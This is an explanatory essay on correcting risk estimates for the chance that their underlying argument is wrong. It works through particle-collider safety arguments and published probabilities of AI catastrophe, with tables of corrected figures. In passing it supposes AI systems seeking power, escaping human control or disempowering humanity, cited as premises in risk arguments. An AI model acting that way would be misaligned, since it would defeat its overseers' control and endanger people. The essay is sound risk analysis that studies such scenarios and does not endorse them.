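An argument that puts a risk at one in a billion, or at 99.9%, might contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually much larger than one in a billion or 0.1%. A reader who allows for this should hold a less extreme estimate than the argument gives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out this correction in *Probing the Improbable*, during the debate over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. It barely changes most published estimates of AI catastrophe, but it can greatly change those near 0% or 100%.

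### Deriving the correction

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The total probability of X has to cover both cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), the argument's own number, *p*. The reader has to supply the failure chance *q*, which is P(not A), and the fallback probability *f*, which is P(X | not A). Since P(A) is 1 − *q*,

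corrected *p* = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *f*.

As an illustration, Ord and colleagues set both *q* and *f* at one in a thousand. The corrected risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report.

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the size of the shift:

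corrected *p* − *p* = *q* × (*f* − *p*).

Every estimate moves towards the fallback, by a fraction *q* of the distance between them. If the estimate equals the fallback, it stays put.

Correcting for a possibly flawed argument tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so practically any estimate that replaced it would be higher, and the reverse holds for an estimate of 99.9%. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for an arbitrary estimate, a flawed argument can overstate the risk as easily as understate it. For estimates in the middle, the correction matters little in either direction. An error term that doubles a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

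### How often arguments fail

To get a rough value for *q*, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. By one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even that range is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

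They also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

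Arguments about superintelligence are probably less reliable than published biomedical papers, since nobody can run the experiment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 299 AI researchers judged one such argument, which claims that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Many estimates of catastrophe don't depend on this argument, but a person whose estimate does, and who agrees with the median respondent, should put *q* near 50%. The 10% used in the calculations below is therefore fairly favorable to the arguments.

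### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of strange matter that would convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. The main reply was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them. An influential 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

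Ord and colleagues point out that the analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.3%.

With a fallback of one in a thousand, the corrected risk would be about 3 in a million, or 1,500 times the published limit.

The analysis turned out to have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if such collisions destroyed planets, anyone left to ask the question would be living on a planet that happened to survive. Their improved calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original figure. So a safety argument can fail without the danger being real, and a high chance of failure doesn't by itself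 imply a high fallback.

The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments for its safety, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and then the ones that cosmic rays make would have got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that was wrong too, the dangerous kind would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues commend this design because two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have only a 1% chance of both failing.

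They still thought the safety report shouldn't be the final word. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that would require

*q* × *f* ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

If the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 10,000, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for so low a value. The LHC has since run without a catastrophe, but this is little evidence of who was right, because survival was also very likely if the corrected risk was one in a million.

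Mangano gave a much lower estimate in a talk at Oxford, where he spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If his argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the probability of catastrophe in that case is only one in a billion, the corrected risk is about 10<sup>−13</sup>. That is 10<sup>27</sup> times as high as 10<sup>−40</sup>, so the original estimate has almost no effect on the result.

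Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's one in a billion at face value. The result is

0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>,

still a hundred times the report's number.

Ord and colleagues argue that the correction doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about tiny probabilities of enormous harm, and argues that it doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Most people who worry about AI therefore don't need the correction to make their case. It matters more for people who dismiss the risk because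 they estimate its probability to be very small.

### Returning to the prior

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes the same point with an election. In its example, a forecasting model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. The reader should be much less confident than that, because programmers write bugs and staff publish results with the candidates' names swapped more often than one time in a billion.

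Alexander also suggests falling back on the prior, the probability that the reader held before seeing the argument. For two candidates and no other information, that is 50%. Keeping the model's number because an error could go either way would be a mistake. If an insane person reported that an angel had given the incumbent the same odds, nobody would accept the figure just because it was equally likely to be too high or too low.

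Lotteries are an exception. Bob has one ticket in a billion, and someone may have fixed the draw. But there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for any other player, so his chance stays at one in a billion. In the formula, *f* equals *p*, so the shift is zero.

The correction also limits how much one argument can reassure people. Some commenters on the website LessWrong had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of an LHC disaster at around 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Alexander replies that someone who is 99% sure of an argument can let it lower their probability by at most a factor of 100, because even if *p* is zero, *q* × *f* is still 1% of the fallback. In the post's most extreme example, a creationist calculates odds of 10<sup>4,478,296</sup> to 1 that God created the living cell, based on the chance of its proteins coming together at random. The arithmetic may well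 be correct, but evolution doesn't assemble proteins purely at random.

### The main estimates, corrected

The table shows the correction for estimates from the bottom, middle and top of the range, assuming a 10% chance of failure and a fallback of 5%, the median among AI researchers.

| Estimate | Corrected | Change in percentage points | Risk multiplied by | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | That chance multiplied by | Log-odds (base 10) |
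|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 0.51% | +0.5 | 51 | 99.99% → 99.49% | 0.995 | −4.0 → −2.3 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.84% | +0.5 | 2.2 | 99.62% → 99.16% | 0.995 | −2.4 → −2.1 |
| 5% (AI researchers) | 5% | 0 | 1 | 95% → 95% | 1 | −1.3 → −1.3 |
| 25% (AI safety leaders) | 23% | −2 | 0.92 | 75% → 77% | 1.03 | −0.5 → −0.5 |
| 95% (Yudkowsky's lower limit) | 86% | −9 | 0.91 | 5% → 14% | 2.8 | +1.3 → +0.8 |
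| 99.9% (Yampolskiy) | 90.4% | −9.5 | 0.91 | 0.1% → 9.6% | 96 | +3.0 → +1.0 |

Which estimate the correction moves most depends on the measure. In percentage points, it moves Yampolskiy's most. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the correction lowers his expected deaths by about 760 million and raises LeCun's by only about 40 million. But LeCun's risk rises by a factor of 51, while Yampolskiy's falls by less than a tenth. The reverse is true of the chance of survival, which rises by a factor of 96 for Yampolskiy and hardly changes for LeCun. In base-10 log-odds, the shifts are similar, at 1.7 for LeCun and 2.0 for Yampolskiy, and the gap between their estimates shrinks from 7 to 3.3.

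The ratio of risk matters most to someone deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. For example, a measure that halves the risk and costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe is worth taking only if the risk is above 0.2%. LeCun's upper limit is below that threshold before the correction and above it afterwards. The chance of survival matters more to someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless. An effort that succeeds only in worlds where humanity has some chance looks much better if the chance of survival is 9.6% than if it is 0.1%.

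With these values of *q* and *f*, every corrected estimate falls between 0.5% and 90.5%. Yampolskiy's estimate could stay above 99% only if the chance that his argument fails were below about 1%.

The correction still leaves the two camps far apart. Yudkowsky's 95% becomes 86%, still far above almost every group's median. Lowering 95% to the safety leaders' 25% would take a failure chance of 78%, which means thinking the argument for doom is more likely wrong than right. Raising 0.01% to the superforecasters' 0.38% takes a failure chance of only 7%, because the 5% fallback is much closer to 0.01% than to 95%.

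### Choosing the fallback

The next table keeps the failure chance at 10% and changes only the fallback.

| Estimate | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.019% | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.84% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 23% | 27.5% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 86% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 94.9% |

The choice of fallback hardly affects the highest estimates, which fall by 4.5 to 10 percentage points in every column, but it almost entirely determines the corrected values of the lowest. Depending on the fallback, the corrected value of the 0.01% estimate varies by a factor of more than 260, and the superforecasters' 0.38% can rise or fall.

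People who would defend 50% think that without a good argument nobody has any idea what will happen. Walter Wagner, a science teacher, gave the crudest version of this reasoning on *The Daily Show*. *Mathematical Illiteracy* recounts that he said the LHC would either destroy the world or not, so "the best guess is 1 in 2". The same reasoning would give a lottery ticket an even chance of winning, because it either wins or loses.

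A more careful person might be indifferent about each safeguard instead of the final outcome. If catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that in a model of AI risk with several layers of protection, indifference gives a higher probability of doom than it might first appear, because of how the layers relate to one another. If the same weakness tends to defeat all four safeguards, the answer is closer to 50% than to 6%. The fallback estimate therefore depends on what a person claims to be ignorant about.

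Using the median AI researcher's 5% as the fallback estimate seems reasonable, but the fallback is meant for the case where the argument fails, and some of those researchers may have reached 5% by partly accepting that argument. Their 5% also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, so it is too high a fallback for extinction by 2100.

A fallback of 0.1% suits people who reason from history. No technology has wiped out humanity so far, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended at 0.12%. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argues that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter on the post replied that the reasonable prior is that it won't arrive soon, because it could arrive in any of many decades. On this view, anyone who wants a higher number has to justify it, and being unsure isn't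 enough to justify 1%.

Some people would put the fallback well above 50%. If they think doom is likely when we don't know an AI's goals, their fallback is close to Yudkowsky's own estimate, and the correction barely changes an estimate of 95%.

The formula can't settle this because *f*, the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, depends on how it fails. If LeCun is wrong that AI won't seek power unless someone builds in the desire, AI systems may well seek power by default, and *f* should be higher than for somebody who had never considered the question. If his claim is merely unsupported, the reader returns to the prior. Similarly, if the case for near-certain doom fails because AI systems turn out to have goals that leave room for humans, people are much safer, and *f* should be lower than if the reasoning merely has a gap.

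A few researchers have built a choice of this kind into their models. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* gives an explicit weight to priors from outside the model, which serves much the same purpose as *q*. People who discussed the model recommended a higher weight than the default, partly because so few people had scrutinised the arguments about how hard alignment is. Making the weight explicit lets readers see the choice, but someone still has to make it. The main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is that nobody can justify such numbers to a sceptic, and this applies to the fallback too.

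*Big Bang, Low Bar* treats this as less of a problem. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also lacked a large set of past trials when they warned against the launch. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough judgements. Because the judgements are rough, there is good reason to try several fallbacks, as in the table, and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one.

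### Matching the deadline, the outcome and the condition

A fallback has to answer the same question as the estimate it corrects. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. Correcting it with the AI researchers' 5% would give 0.5%, a 5,000-fold increase. Most of that increase would come from adding the risk of later decades to a forecast about the next eight years. The AI experts in the same tournament gave 0.02% for extinction by 2030, so a matched correction is

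0.9 × 0.0001% + 0.1 × 0.02% ≈ 0.0021%.

This is still a 21-fold increase, but the result is only about 1 in 48,000. A large ratio can leave a risk very small.

Achiam's estimate of one in a million for the ten years from 2022 would rise to about the same level with the same fallback. If the fallback were instead Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for the decade from 2026, Achiam's estimate would rise to over 1%, more than 10,000 times the original. Hubinger's figure isn't a fair match either, because it covers a later decade and draws on four more years of AI progress. But it shows how quickly a reasonable-looking fallback for a near deadline can go out of date.

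For extinction by 2100, each tournament group's estimate can serve as the fallback for the other's. With a 10% failure chance, the superforecasters' 0.38% rises to 0.64% and the experts' 3% falls to 2.7%. The experts' number is then about 4 times the superforecasters', down from 8. Most of this narrowing comes from the rise in the superforecasters' estimate, though the experts' median does fall by slightly over a quarter of a percentage point.

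The estimates being compared should also depend on the same conditions. Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's assume that someone builds superintelligence, while the 5% from AI researchers includes the chance that nobody does. Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 is a closer match. Correcting toward it lowers 95% to 89% and 99.9% to 94%, which are smaller changes than in the first table. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100, also conditional on AGI by 2070, would lower 95% to about 86%.

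### Which numbers already include the correction

The correction is meant for the output of an argument. If a person has already allowed for the chance of being wrong, applying it again counts the same doubt twice. Two rounds with a 10% failure chance are the same as one round with 19%, because

1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19.

With a 5% fallback, a second round would take 95% from 86% down to 78%, and 0.38% from 0.84% up to 1.26%.

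*In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from their credence "all things considered". Someone might give a conclusion 80% based on their own assessment of the argument, and 60% after allowing for people who disagree. The essay recommends publishing the 80%, because others can then combine it with their own views without double counting. Few people say which credence they are giving, so readers usually have to guess.

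If an overall judgement mixes an argument's probability with a fallback probability *f*, and *q* is the chance that the argument fails, the judgement must lie between *q* × *f* and 1 − *q* × (1 − *f*). These bounds give a partial test of whether a judgement already allows for the argument failing, because they limit how large a failure chance it could include.

| Estimate | Fallback | Largest failure chance it could include |
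|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.38%, superforecasters, by 2100 | 3% | 13% |
| 5%, AI researchers | 5% | 100% |
| 25%, AI safety leaders | 5% | 79% |
| 95%, Yudkowsky's lower limit | 38% | 8% |
| 99.9%, Yampolskiy | 38% | 0.2% |

Someone can pass the test without having allowed for model uncertainty, but anyone who fails it either allowed for it only slightly or has a different fallback in mind.

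The superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the tournament could already include an allowance for error. For example, if it includes a 10% chance that the experts' 3% is right, the superforecasters' own reasoning would give about 0.09%, and the rest would be the allowance. They had spent months reading the experts' arguments, so many of them probably made some allowance. If they did, raising the median to 0.84% would count the same uncertainty twice.

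Their 0.0001% for 2030 is harder to defend this way, since it allows a failure chance of at most 0.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that these forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Their 2022 numbers couldn't have accounted for that new reason for doubt, so correcting for it now isn't double counting.

The AI researchers' survey median of 5% doesn't change in the first table because the table uses 5% as the fallback, so the lack of change isn't evidence that the researchers are right or wrong. With the superforecasters' 0.38% as the fallback, the median would fall to 4.5%. If researchers choose 5% mainly because they can't rule catastrophe out, the number may be almost entirely an allowance for error. For example, a researcher who sees no good argument for doom, but gives a 10% chance that this is a mistake and a 50% chance of catastrophe if so, also arrives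 at 5%. Correcting that answer for model uncertainty would count the same doubt twice.

Whether a group's number includes the correction also depends on how someone combined the answers. Suppose nine people trust an argument that gives 0.01%, and a tenth rejects it and answers 5%. The group's mean is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%,

which is the corrected value in the first table. The median is 0.01%, the same as if the tenth person had agreed with everyone else. A mean therefore contains a correction in which the failure chance is the share of dissenters, while a median contains only whatever allowance its members made for themselves. This is one argument for looking at the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% as well as their median.

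Carlsmith's argument multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which already allows for the chance that any of them is false. Here *q* covers other problems, such as badly wrong probabilities or routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Carlsmith writes that learning that one or more premises were false would make him "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, so he doesn't think the missing routes add much. His probabilities also already allow for some general doubt. A further correction would change his 5.1% to 4.6% with a 0.1% fallback, or to 9.6% with a 50% fallback. A year later he revised his estimate to more than 10%, a larger change than either correction would make.

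An estimate built from a list of steps can also be too low, if the list omits some ways a catastrophe could happen. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a researcher at MIRI, replies to a philosophy blogger who multiplied five probabilities and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The researcher objects that the steps leave out a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual loss of control in which humans can't keep up. People could also use an obedient AI to do something terrible, which the blogger separately gives an 8% chance. If these objections are right, the fallback is above 2.6% and the correction raises the estimate.

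The correction changes Thorstad's 0.00002% more than any other argument-based estimate. With a 10% failure chance and a fallback of 1%, the median estimate of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, it rises to 0.1%, about 5,000 times the original. With Carlsmith's 5% as the fallback, it rises to 0.5%.

It matters whether one corrects the whole argument or each step. Suppose we correct only Thorstad's two lowest answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, using Carlsmith's 40% as the fallback for each. They become 4.1% and 4.5%, and the product of all six premises is

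0.75 × 0.20 × 0.041 × 0.30 × 0.045 × 0.98 ≈ 0.008%.

That is about a sixtieth of the 0.5% that comes from correcting the argument as a whole. Correcting each premise separately assumes that the two errors are independent, so the chance of being wrong about both is only 1%. If the same mistaken picture of AI led to both low numbers, that chance is closer to 10%, and correcting the whole argument gives the better estimate.

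Among the estimates above 90%, Yudkowsky's 95% could already include a modest allowance for model uncertainty, since it is compatible with a failure chance of up to 8% if the fallback is 38%. The MIRI researcher defends such confidence as the result of years of looking for ways to make superintelligence safe and finding none. Those failed attempts are evidence, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent arguments would be, because researchers who share a picture of the problem may all be missing the same solution.

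The researcher also thinks that a non-expert who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. In the formula, such a reader should use a higher failure chance than the authors do. So even if Yudkowsky's number needs no correction as a statement of his own belief, readers who adopt it because of the book should still correct it.

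Yampolskiy's 99.9% is very unlikely to include a reasonable allowance for his argument being wrong. Even if the probability of catastrophe would still be 38% in that case, his estimate leaves at most a 0.2% chance that the argument is wrong. His highest figure, 99.999999%, leaves less than 1 in 50 million. For an ordinary biomedical paper, the retraction rate alone would suggest a failure chance of about 0.2% or higher.

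### Exact zeros

The correction turns 0% into *q* × *f*, which is 0.5% when the failure chance *q* is 10% and the fallback *f* is 5%. All of that 0.5% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The change in percentage points is about the same as for LeCun's 0.01%, but the ratio is undefined because the original estimate is zero.

Ord and colleagues say that scientific reports quite often call a disaster impossible. This means only that it is impossible if current beliefs are correct, so there may still be a real risk. Alexander extends the point to mathematics, where accepted proofs have turned out to contain mistakes. A proof gives its theorem a probability of 100%, so the only remaining doubt is whether the proof is correct.

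An overall probability of zero is a stronger claim. It requires either no chance that the reasoning is flawed, or no chance of catastrophe even if it is flawed. Andreessen may believe one of these, or may only mean that the idea is silly.

The tournament's median is the same whatever the seven participants who answered zero meant. With the experts' 3% as the fallback, the zeros for extinction by 2100 become 0.3%, which is still below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. But a single zero makes an average of log-odds minus infinity, and Samotsvety's method of combining forecasts could handle one only because it discards the lowest answer.
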